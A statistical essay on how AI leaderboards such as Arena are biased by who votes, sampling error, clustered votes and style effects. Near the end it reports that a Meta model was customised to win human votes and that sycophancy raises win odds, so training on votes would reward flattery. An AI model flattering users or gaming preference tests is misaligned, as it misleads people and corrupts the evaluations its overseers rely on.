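Bradley and colleagues (2021) made a similar check in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, comparing three surveys with health authorities' count of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The largest survey, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group with Facebook, invited a random sample of Facebook users every day and collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000 per wave, and an online panel by Axios and Ipsos had about 1,000 respondents.

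By May 2021 the Facebook survey overestimated vaccine uptake by 17 points and the Household Pulse by 14, though both had tiny margins of error. The Axios–Ipsos panel stayed close to the official count. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey's effective sample size fell below 10. A random sample of nine people would typically miss by about 17 points, as the Facebook survey did.

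The Facebook survey also ran in India, where it overestimated uptake by an average of 37 points between May and September 2021, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. A survey by the polling company CVoter, with about a tenth as many respondents, was off by 14 points. Smaller surveys also overestimated uptake in Germany. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with the official vaccination rate for people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 9.8 points, and the estimates were significantly too high in 24 surveys and significantly too low in five.

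Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, replied to a draft of the American study in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that their survey overestimated vaccination but dispute what ρ reveals about the survey. Meng's identity assumes that people's recorded answers are true, but respondents may misunderstand a question about vaccination or hide that they have not had the vaccine. If an analyst puts a survey's whole error into the identity, the resulting ρ mixes selection with measurement error.

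Two of their examples show the problem. In one, half the population has had the vaccine and an interviewer visits a random sample, but is so intimidating that everyone claims to have had it. The survey is off by 50 points, and the calculated ρ is large although there was no selection. In the other, only vaccinated people answer, and half of them misread the question and say no. The survey reports 50%, which happens to be correct, so the calculated ρ is close to zero even though the selection is severe.

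The surveys also worded their questions differently. The Facebook survey asked people whether they had been vaccinated, while Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had been and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of several answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani suggest that unvaccinated people may have found it easier to answer truthfully when they could at least say that a relative had received the vaccine. They had no experiment to test this, so it is unclear how much of the 17 points came from who responded and how much from how they answered.

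Their reply also shows that ρ can change while people's willingness to answer stays the same. In one of their models, half the population is half as likely as the rest to get vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. The survey overestimates uptake by 3 percentage points when 20% of the more willing half are vaccinated, and by 12 when 80% are. Similarly, a leaderboard's voters could give an accurate result for two models with similar styles but a badly biased one for two models that differ in a quality that voters and other users value differently.

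Reinhart and Tibshirani argue that their survey was meant to track changes and compare places, not to estimate a national percentage. By early May 2021, its ranking of the states by vaccination agreed well with the official one. Even on March 27, one of its worst days for this purpose, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well. The effective sample size of 10 (20 in the draft) therefore applies only to estimating the national percentage.

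This defence works for the states because the survey was too high nearly everywhere. It is weaker for leaderboards, even though they also exist to rank things, because selection would often favor some models over others. If voters like long answers more than other AI users do, long-winded models gain at the expense of terse ones, and the order changes.

### A leaderboard with 400,000 voters

To see what the identity implies for a leaderboard, suppose that a billion people use AI models and that 400,000 of them vote, each comparing models A and B once. The fraction who answer, f, is then 0.0004. Assume that opinion among all users is evenly split, so that σ is 0.5, and that the correlation between voting and preferring A is 0.001. Then:

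bias = 0.001 × √(0.9996/0.0004) × 0.5 = 0.001 × 50 × 0.5 = 0.025

The leaderboard shows that 52.5% of users prefer A, which is 2.5 points too high. The effective sample size is 0.0004 / (0.9996 × 0.001²), or about 400, so a random sample with one-thousandth as many voters would be about as accurate. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.08 points, and the bias is over 30 times as large. On the Elo scale, A would appear 17 points ahead of an equally popular model. In Arena's text ranking of late November 2026, 15 points separated first place from fourth.

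A ρ of 0.001 here means that about 420 of every million users who prefer A vote, compared with 380 of every million who prefer B. A difference of that size could easily arise if A's developer has a slightly more enthusiastic following, or if A is better at the kind of task that brings people to the site.

If another 400,000 users join in the same proportions, the leaderboard still shows 52.5% and the effective sample size stays at about 400. However, ρ rises to 0.0014 because it depends on the fraction of users who answer as well as on how selective they are.

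The ρ of 0.001 is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true value for Arena or any other leaderboard. Borrowing a value from another survey would not help. Meng's 0.005 came from an election in which he assumed that 1% of the population had answered. Applied to this leaderboard, 0.005 would give a bias of 12.5 points and an effective sample size of 16. In both settings, the bias is 2.5 points when people on one side of a question are about a tenth less likely to take part, but this corresponds to a ρ of 0.005 in the election and 0.001 on the leaderboard. Meng hoped that analysts could carry values of ρ from one election to the next, where the voters, the question and the kind of survey are much the same, but all three are different when people vote between two AI models.

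The example therefore shows how small a difference in participation would have to be before anyone could safely ignore it, not how large Arena's error is. To keep the bias under half a percentage point, users who prefer A and users who prefer B would have to vote at rates within about 2% of each other.

### Who votes on Arena and what they ask

There is little information about Arena's voters. The company reports users in 150 countries but does not ask voters for their age, sex or occupation before they vote. The best public evidence is in the vote records. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a log of 1,799,991 battles from April 2023 to August 2024. For each battle, the log gives the language of the prompt, the length of the conversation, and whether it involved code or mathematics. A language model later added seven tags for what the prompt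 demanded, such as creativity or specialist knowledge. The log identifies voters only by a code derived from their network address. Colleagues in one office may share an address, and one person may vote from several, so even the number of voters is uncertain.

An analyst can therefore count the prompts that involve code, but cannot tell how many participants are programmers. The two are worth separating because a teacher who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula adds to the share of coding prompts without judging the answer as a programmer would, while a programmer may judge a recipe by a programmer's tastes.

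Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users between the site's launch and January 2024. The prompts were in more than 100 languages, but 77% were in English and 5% in Chinese. Russian, German, Spanish, French and Japanese each made up less than 2%. Some people who wrote in English will have had another first language, so voters may have come from more varied places than their prompts suggest. These shares are also almost three years old, from a time when the site mainly attracted people interested in AI.

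The topics were more varied than the languages. An automatic method sorted the English prompts into 600 groups, and the largest contained only about 1% of them. The choice of topic could greatly affect the result. Chiang and colleagues drew 30 prompts from each of several groups and had an AI judge compare the answers of GPT-4 with those of Llama 2 70B, a weaker model from Meta. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. The figures are imprecise with so few prompts, but the gap is far too wide to be chance. GPT-4 would win 75% of the time on a site that received equal numbers of these two requests, but 58% on one that received nine film requests for every programming request.

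It is also unclear how often visitors vote when offered the chance. Arena reported 82 million votes and 700 million conversations in mid-2026, or about 12 votes per 100 conversations. Some conversations offer no vote, so this is not a response rate. The rate would be 12% if every conversation had offered exactly one vote, and 47% if only a quarter had. Arena could calculate the real rate by counting the battles that ended without a vote. It could also check whether visitors skip more often when the prompt is hard, the answers are long or two strong models meet, which outsiders can't tell from the published votes.

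### Recruiting voters from many countries

Researchers can learn more about the effect of who takes part if they recruit the participants themselves. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,500 recruits born in 75 countries, including samples that matched the populations of Britain and the United States on several traits. Participants answered questions about themselves and what they wanted from an AI model before holding 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. Researchers can therefore link each score to the participant's age, sex, country and views, which Arena's log does not record.

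The topics participants raised varied by age and region. Participants over 55 talked more about elections and travel, while those under 25 talked more about relationships and finding work. People in the United States raised abortion more often than people in almost every other region. Kirk and colleagues also ranked the models separately by participants' region, and several models moved up or down by a number of places, so the order of a leaderboard would have depended on which region's votes it used.

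Some of this variation came from the design. The researchers asked for two conversations on any subject, two about values and two about a controversial matter, so politics came up far more often than it would in ordinary use. Differences in the rankings could reflect what people asked as well as what they liked, and some regions had few participants. Recruitment did not remove self-selection either. The participants had signed up to an online platform for paid studies and could hold a conversation in English, which leaves out most people in many of the 75 countries. But the researchers know who took part, so they can at least see which groups are missing.

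## Sampling error and why published margins are too narrow

Even if a leaderboard's voters were a perfect cross-section of AI users, its scores would be slightly wrong, because the site records only some of the battles those users might have had. This sampling error is the only source of error for which Arena publishes a figure, the ± beside each score.

### What the ± covers

Arena's margins are 95% confidence intervals, so a score of 1507 ±5 has an interval from 1502 to 1512. Until July 2025, Arena calculated them by resampling. A program drew votes at random from the real ones, putting each back before drawing the next, until it had a new set of the same size. Some votes therefore appeared more than once and others not at all. The program recalculated every score from the new set and repeated the process many times, and the spread of the results gave the margin. Arena then switched to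 a formula that gives nearly identical margins with far less computing.

If Arena repeated its vote collection many times in the same way, and the method's assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score that unlimited votes of the same kind would produce. Errors that recur in every repetition do not widen the interval.

A poor fit of the Bradley-Terry model doesn't widen the published margin much. Chiang and colleagues used the "sandwich" estimate, a formula that still works when one strength score per AI model cannot reproduce the pattern of wins. In that case, it measures the scatter around the best-fitting scores, but not how badly those scores fit.

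Arena's reweighting of votes widens the margins because it lets a few votes on rarely matched pairs move the scores further. This may be one reason that, in September 2026, models with more votes had wider margins than their vote counts would suggest. In the ranking that IT之家 published, Claude Fable 5.1 had 2,906 votes and a margin of ±11. Claude Opus 4.6 had about 25 times as many votes, which should have cut the margin to a fifth, or ±2.2, but its margin was ±4.

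Adding votes can narrow the margin of error while introducing a new bias. Arena reported that the votes it added from direct chats in May 2026 tightened its intervals. But those votes also favored the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena estimated both effects and removed them from the scores, but the margins would have narrowed just as much if it had missed them.

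### A two-point lead

Arena uses the intervals to give each model a rank spread, the range from its best possible rank to its worst. The best is the rank the model would have if its true score were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom. The worst is the rank it would have in the opposite case. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

In September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the text ranking with a score of 1507 ±5. Five other models in the top ten had intervals that reached above 1502, the bottom of its interval, so it could have ranked anywhere from first to at least sixth. Claude Fable 5.1, in third place with far fewer votes, could have ranked anywhere from first to at least eleventh.

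Checking whether two intervals overlap is a conservative test of whether the scores differ. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin for the gap between them is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. For margins of ±5 and ±4, this is √(25 + 16), or 6.4 points. A gap of eight points would therefore be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level, even though the two intervals would overlap.

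Claude Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 was only two points, or a 50.3% share of decisive votes between them. The margin for a share near 50% is 1.96 × 0.5 / √n, where n is the number of independent votes. For the margin to be as small as the lead, which is 0.288 percentage points before rounding:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.00288)² ≈ 116,000

So Arena would need about 116,000 decisive votes on this one pair. Even then, a real lead of two points would pass the test only half the time, because the measured lead would fall below its true value as often as above it. Passing four times out of five would take about 237,000 votes. Fable 5 had 27,189 votes across all its opponents.

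Indirect comparisons through other opponents narrow the margin of error for the gap, but only to about 6.4 points. Cutting it to two points would take roughly ten times as many votes for each model, and a buyer choosing between two models this close would gain little from the extra precision.

Even if every assumption held, about 21 of the 427 models in the November 2026 text table would have true scores outside their 95% intervals by chance. The top score in a tight group is especially likely to be too high by chance, so it will tend to fall as more votes come in.

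### Votes from the same person

These calculations treat every vote as independent. But a voter who likes short answers will tend to vote for them, so ten of that person's votes provide less information about AI users than one vote from each of ten people. LMArena's introductory example for its scoring code loads only the names of the two models and the winner of each battle. A margin calculated from those three columns cannot account for multiple votes from the same person.

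Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people in one household or village. They measure it with the design effect, which is how many times larger the variance is than in a simple random sample of the same size. If each voter casts b votes, and r is the correlation between two votes from the same voter, then:

design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × r

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of one person's b votes. If each vote has variance σ² and any two votes have correlation r, the sum has variance b × σ² + b × (b − 1) × r × σ², where the second term is the covariance between votes. Dividing by b² gives the variance of that person's average, which is σ²/b multiplied by the design effect. This is the same as for independent votes when r is 0, and rises to σ², the variance of a single vote, when r is 1.

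When some people vote much more than others, b should be the vote-weighted cluster size, which is the average number of votes cast by the person behind a randomly chosen vote. The Arena log of 2023 and 2024 allows a rough calculation. Chen and colleagues, who used it to study how voters' standards change, analysed 1,260,967 votes from 398,059 voter identifiers and found that the most active 1% had cast 22% of them. That is about 70 votes for each of the most active identifiers, compared with 2.5 for each of the rest. The vote-weighted size is therefore:

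0.22 × 70 + 0.78 × 2.5 ≈ 17

The real figure must be higher, because some people in each group voted more than others. A plain average of only 3.2 votes per identifier would hide most of the problem. The table shows the design effect for three possible correlations and how it would change a margin of ±4.

| Correlation between one voter's votes (assumed) | Design effect | Effective sample size | ±4 becomes |
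|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1,084,000 | ±4.3 |
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 695,000 | ±5.4 |
| 0.10 | 2.6 | 480,000 | ±6.5 |

With a correlation of 0.05, the number of votes needed to confirm the two-point lead would rise from 116,000 to about 210,000. However, the correlations in the table are assumptions, and the calculation treats all of a person's votes as measuring the same quantity. That is reasonable when estimating how much voters like long answers. For the score of a single model, it probably overstates the problem, because someone who votes 70 times on a site with a hundred models may judge any one of them only once or twice. But anyone who votes from several network addresses appears in the log as several voters, which makes the design effect look smaller than it is.

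Instead of relying on these assumptions, Arena could measure the effect by resampling voters rather than votes, so that all of a person's votes enter or leave the sample together. It could also resample whole weeks, because a news event or site change may affect many votes at once. When Chen and colleagues allowed for correlation between votes in the same week, the standard error of one trend they estimated rose from 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points. Trends are particularly sensitive to weekly events, so the effect on scores may be much smaller.

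The design effect can be far larger on a safety rating panel, where a few people each judge hundreds of answers. Suppose ten raters each label 500 different answers, and the correlation between labels from the same rater is 0.05. The design effect is then about 26, so the 5,000 labels give only as much precision as roughly 190 independent ones.

### Two votes that changed the top model

Another way to test a ranking is to remove a few votes and see whether the order changes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched for small sets of votes whose removal would put another model first. One of their datasets was an older public release from Chatbot Arena with 57,477 votes. Those votes form 1.65 billion pairs and far more sets of three or more, so testing every combination was impractical.

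Huang and colleagues estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, and recalculate the scores exactly. Any change of leader they report is therefore real, but their method may miss other sets of votes whose removal would also change the order. They applied it to several AI leaderboards, to judgements by AI models, and to basketball and tennis results.

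| Data | Judges | Dropped to change first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Site visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Site visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena (web pages) | Site visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | Site visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
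| MT-bench (80 prepared questions) | AI models | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench (80 prepared questions) | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Two versions of GPT-4 held the top two places on Chatbot Arena. The second-placed version had lost one battle each to the models ranked 43rd and 45th, and removing those two battles moved it into first place. Surprising results like these affect a score the most. If a model has a 95% chance of winning a battle, a loss lowers its score 19 times as much as a win raises it.

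Even so, two votes can overturn only a tiny lead. For a model with 5,000 battles, mostly against opponents of similar strength, removing two such defeats would raise its score by about a quarter of a point, while its sampling margin would be nearly ±10 points. The two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, and the order of two models that close can change easily under any method.

The basketball result supports this reading. The outcome of a basketball game doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top team. A ranking can therefore be sensitive to a few results even when every result is correct. The method also deliberately picks the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, so losing two votes at random would have been very unlikely to change the leader on Chatbot Arena.

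In slides about the work, Huang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data would change it. This threshold is hard to apply to a leaderboard with many models, because each takes part in only a small share of the battles. One percent of the votes behind Arena's text table in November 2026 was about 92,000, more than any model in the September top ten had received in total. By this standard, any lead on the table would be questionable.

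The number of models also complicates the comparison with MT-bench, the only AI leaderboard in the study to pass the 1% test. Huang and colleagues think its expert judges and carefully designed questions probably explain its stability. But MT-bench ranks only six models, so each takes part in about a third of the comparisons, and 1% of the data is a much smaller share of any one model's comparisons than on Chatbot Arena. The study also found that stability depends partly on the gap between first and second place.

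The study shows that readers should not treat a narrow first place as a fact about the models. Replacing exact ranks with ranks based on intervals does not fully solve the problem, because on some leaderboards dropping a few votes still meant a model was no longer the sole leader. The method can also help choose which votes to inspect. When the researchers asked an AI model about the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, it judged both unlike what a typical user would prefer.

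### Why more data can make an interval worse

A margin that leaves out some of the error can become more misleading as the data grow. Solomon Messing tested this in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* with 4,676 Arena battles. Three AI judges scored each battle using five differently worded sets of instructions, for 15 combinations of judge and wording. Messing took the average over all 15 as the true value, then repeatedly drew a sample of battles, used the scores from just one combination, and calculated the usual 95% interval.

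The intervals contained the true value about as often as they should with 100 battles, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. Each judge is a little more generous or strict than average, and scoring more battles doesn't change that. As the sample grows, the interval narrows around that one judge's average and eventually excludes the true value.

Suppose a judge overstates a model's win share by two percentage points, and the true share is about 50%. With 100 battles, the standard error is 5 points, so the bias hardly matters and about 93% of the 95% confidence intervals contain the true share. With 2,000 battles, the standard error falls to 1.1 points and only 57% do. With 20,000 battles, practically every interval misses. The estimate is slightly more accurate with more battles because its variance is smaller, but the interval is far too narrow for the error that remains.

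Messing also calculated wider intervals that allowed for differences between judges and wordings, and these contained the true value at least 95% of the time. The 78% figure applies to these AI judges, not to Arena's human voters. It may also be too favorable to the judges, since the test treated their joint average as the truth and would have missed any error they all shared. But the same problem occurs whenever a bias stays constant while the sample grows, as it would if a leaderboard kept attracting the same kind of visitor.

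Differences in how carefully people judge can have a similar effect. Suppose models A, B and C are evenly spaced in strength, and careful judges prefer A to B 88% of the time while careless judges do so 62% of the time. With equal numbers of each, A beats B in 75% of comparisons, and B beats C equally often. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that A will beat C about 90% of the time. But careful judges prefer A to C 98% of the time and careless ones 73%, which averages 86%. No single set of scores fits all three results, however many comparisons are collected.

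Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, simulated judges who differed in their sensitivity to differences in quality. The standard Bradley-Terry intervals contained the true scores too rarely, and the shortfall grew with the number of comparisons. A model that also estimated each judge's sensitivity kept coverage close to 95%, as expected, since the same model had generated the simulated data. The failure of the standard intervals is more informative because real judges also differ in sensitivity.

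When the researchers had ten AI judges compare answers from Chatbot Arena, the adjustment moved GPT-4 from third place to first. The method suits panels whose judges each make many comparisons. It would be hard to apply to Arena's visitors, since most vote too few times for anyone to estimate how carefully they judge.

### How far election polls miss

Election polls let researchers check published margins against real results. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr et al., 2018) examined 4,221 polls from the last three weeks before 608 US state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The polls' root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared miss, was about 3.5 percentage points. A typical poll-sized random sample of 800 people has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The real errors were therefore about twice as large as the stated margins implied.

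To find out why, the researchers compared polls of the same election. Suppose five polls give a candidate 51%, 52%, 53%, 54% and 55%, and the candidate wins 50% of the vote. The polls average 53%, so they share a bias of three points, and their scatter around that average is the variance. Many elections had too few polls for a simple average to be reliable, so the researchers fitted one statistical model to all 608 elections. The model estimated each election's shared bias and variance, and allowed for late changes in opinion.

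The shared bias averaged about two points in one direction or the other. Pollsters often have trouble reaching the same groups and use similar rules to decide who is likely to vote, so averaging their polls does not remove this bias. The scatter was also larger than simple random sampling would produce, partly because of how pollsters select and weight their samples.

Only part of this comparison would be possible for leaderboards. If several sites ranked the same models, the differences between their rankings would show how much the choice of site matters. But a bias shared by all the sites would not show up, because leaderboards have nothing like an election result to check against.

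Simply doubling a leaderboard's margins would not be safe either. The ratio of two comes from polls of about 800 people, in which sampling error is fairly large and the other errors amounted to about three percentage points. Claude Fable 5's margin of ±5 Elo points in September 2026 corresponds to a standard error of only about 0.4 percentage points in its win share. Nobody has measured the other errors on Arena, but if they were as large as in the polls, they would add about 21 Elo points of error, and the total error would be about eight times the standard error.

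## Measurement error in side-by-side votes

The formulas for selection and sampling assume that every recorded vote is accurate. Measurement error is the gap between the vote a site records and the judgement that vote was meant to capture, and it would remain even if every AI user in the world voted.

Suppose a visitor asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One model answers correctly in a single sentence, the other gives a wrong answer under neat headings, and the visitor votes for the wrong answer. She may sincerely prefer a fuller explanation, in which case her vote records her preference correctly but has poor validity as a measure of accuracy, which is a different concept. Or the headings may have made the answer look more trustworthy than the same words would in plain text, a systematic response effect that pushes votes in the same direction every time. She may also have been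 almost indifferent and might have picked the other answer an hour later, which is random inconsistency.

Random inconsistency affects scores even when it favors no model. If a share p of voters prefer model A, and everyone has a chance e of voting against their own preference, then:

recorded share for A = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5)

If voters prefer model A to model B 60% of the time but vote for the wrong model by mistake 10% of the time, the site records 58% of votes for A, and A's lead shrinks from 70 Elo points to 56. Random mistakes therefore pull the scores together, but they don't change the order of the models if they are equally common for every pair.

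Validity is a bigger worry when readers treat a leaderboard as a ranking of accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and AI models judge machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. They may have missed the factual errors, or noticed them but considered them less serious. On a leaderboard, missed errors seem the more likely problem, because voters often don't know the answers to the questions they ask.

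### Style control on Arena

Sites can neutralize some response effects through their design. If voters tend to favor the answer on the left, for example, a site can assign the sides at random so that each model benefits equally often. The effect of style is harder to neutralize because style is part of the answer.

In August 2024 the group that then ran Arena tried to remove the influence of style statistically. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method, called style control, which extends the Bradley-Terry model. Ordinary Bradley-Terry scoring is a form of logistic regression, a standard way to predict yes-or-no outcomes. Each model has a coefficient β, and the difference between two coefficients gives the logarithm of the odds:

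log odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B)

Multiplying β by about 174 converts it to Elo points.

For style control, a program counts four features of each answer: its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. It then calculates the relative difference between the two answers on each feature:

style difference = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

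Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. An answer of 520 tokens is hardly longer than one of 500, and the formula gives 0.02. An answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20, and the formula gives 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. The program rescales these differences so that one unit is one standard deviation, and the regression adds a coefficient γ for each feature:

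log odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B) + γ(length) × length difference + the same kind of term for headers, bold and lists

The regression estimates all the β and γ values together. It can separate them because a model's answers vary in style from one battle to the next. If A beats B more often when A's answer is longer, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. The new score, β, estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

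Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other had 28% higher odds of winning, equivalent to about 43 Elo points. No formatting feature was worth more than about 5 points. But when LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so if either feature is left out, the other's coefficient includes some of its effect.

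The table shows how several models moved in the overall ranking.

| Model | Rank without control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the adjustment but fell well behind it afterwards. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place. Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus much further than controlling for length alone, probably because Opus used less formatting than its rivals.

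Arena later tested whether tone also affected votes. For *Sentiment Control*, an AI model sorted answers into five classes by tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors had asked the models to make fun of them. These are raw win rates, so they partly reflect which models write cheerfully. When Arena added tone and emoji to the regression, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. The Meta model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025).

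Arena now publishes scores both with and without style control for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. In August 2025 it made ordinary Bradley-Terry the default for search, after noticing that style affected votes on search answers differently. Arena has also used the same regression method to adjust for other biases, such as the preference for the left-hand answer in battles that begin as direct chats.

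### Formatting and vocabulary on Compar:IA

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) later tested a wider range of features on 137,293 decisive votes from French-language conversations on Compar:IA, the French government's arena. The lead author works at Compar:IA. In 11% of the battles, the conversation continued after the vote, so the researchers reconstructed the text that voters had seen when they voted and ignored the rest.

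The analysis covers formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. The main measure of variety is the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words, which hardly depends on an answer's length. For each feature, the table gives the change in an answer's odds of winning when it scores one standard deviation higher than its rival. Every estimate adjusts for which models wrote the answers.

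| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

Lists no longer appeared to matter much once the regression included the features that usually accompany them. The associations with bold text and varied vocabulary were the most stable. Readability added little. Voters showed no preference for either side, as model A won 49.9% of the time, but this may be weak evidence because the researchers describe the published data as balanced by construction.

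Each effect is small in a single battle. Between two otherwise equal models, an 11% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%. But a model that formats every answer heavily has this advantage in every battle. When Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for all the features together, 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places in the ranking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. On the live leaderboard in July 2026, Compar:IA's own style control, which is on by default, moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

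First place for GPT-5.3 may look more plausible than 47th only to someone who already expects it to be a strong model. The researchers therefore compared the rankings with seven sets of capability tests that don't use arena votes. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score that the research group Epoch AI produces, and it covered 38 of the models. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with the index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 for the ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.64 for the fully adjusted ranking.

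The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less well with each of the seven tests than the raw ranking did, but every difference was small enough to be due to chance. The tests also cover many of the same models, so the seven results are not independent. The index did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, which moved far on the live leaderboard. The study therefore does not show that style control makes a ranking less accurate, but it also does not support the assumption that the adjusted ranking better reflects capability.

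### Whether style is bias or part of quality

If voters pick neatly formatted answers regardless of content, style control removes a bias. But stronger models may also organize their answers better, and a numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow. In that case, style control also removes part of the quality it is supposed to isolate. Length raises the same problem, since a longer answer may be padded or more complete.

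The Compar:IA data fit both explanations. Models that formatted more had higher raw scores, with a correlation of 0.60. Among answers of below-median length, those one standard deviation longer had 45% higher odds of winning, compared with 6% among longer answers. Voters seem to have rewarded completeness more than length itself, although the questions behind shorter and longer answers may also have differed. The association between bold text and winning fell from 16% in conversations with a single prompt to 3% in longer ones, while the association with vocabulary changed little. Voters may rely less on appearance after seeing more of a model's work, but those who chose to continue may have been different people with different tasks.

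Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, because the difference between them shows how much a model's position depends on style. They also call for an experiment that randomly assigns voters to see the same answer with or without formatting. LMSYS had announced plans for randomized trials in 2024. Such an experiment would show how much formatting changes votes, but not whether the change is a mistake. To find out, the experimenters could also test whether formatting helps people use the answer, for instance to find a fact faster or follow a recipe with fewer errors.

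Part of the dispute is about the estimand. An attractive layout is a legitimate reason to win if a leaderboard is meant to estimate which answers people enjoy reading, but it causes bias if the leaderboard is meant to estimate which model reasons better, even when voters sincerely like the layout.

### Prolific's analysis of 50,769 votes

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* describes a study that uses recruited participants instead of volunteers. Participants talk with two anonymous models about a subject of their choice, then compare them on task performance, communication style, ease of interaction and trust, and pick an overall winner. By June 2026, 23,707 people in Britain and the United States had cast 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models. Prolific sells access to verified human participants, according to Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop*, so it has a commercial interest in showing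 that ordinary people judge AI models well.

The company tried to predict each vote from the conversations. Its programs used features such as length, structure and flattery, along with quality scores from an AI model, and predicted about 66% of votes correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Using an AI judge that read both conversations changed the accuracy by only about a point, even when the judge also had the participant's earlier explanations. The company also used an AI model to suggest what had decided some of the votes, but adding those features made the predictions 1.4 points worse. Close contests were the hardest to predict.

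Prolific also found that a single factor accounted for 65% of the variance across the four ratings and the overall choice. Participants seem to form one general impression of which model is better and largely repeat it when asked about trust or style, which psychologists call a halo effect. The four ratings therefore provide less independent information than they appear to, though 17% of votes went against the participant's own rating on at least one of the four qualities.

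The 65% and 66% figures measure different things, although the company thinks their match is "probably not a coincidence". Random guessing would predict half the votes correctly, whereas a factor that explained nothing would account for 0% of the variance. The single factor helps explain how people fill in the questionnaire, but it does not limit the accuracy of predicting their choices to 66%.

Flattery had a measurable effect on the votes. An AI model scored the conversations for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. Across 49,383 of the votes, one standard deviation more sycophancy multiplied the odds of winning by 1.33, but that figure also reflects the general strength of the models that flatter. When Prolific added each model's Bradley-Terry strength to the regression, the odds ratio fell to 1.12, which would raise an even chance of winning to about 53%. The drop implies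 that stronger models were more flattering on average. Prolific instead attributes it to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but such models would have lowered the unadjusted ratio.

Answers that expressed an appropriate amount of doubt did slightly worse, with an odds ratio of 0.91. If voters often can't check the facts, as Wu and Aji's results suggest, they may prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct one that expresses doubt.

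Removing the effects of sycophancy, length and unjustified confidence from the scores barely changed the ranking, and the original and adjusted versions had a correlation of 0.99. Flattery may matter more when developers use votes for training. A model trained to win votes would learn to flatter a little more, but if every model did so, the leaderboard ranking would hardly change.

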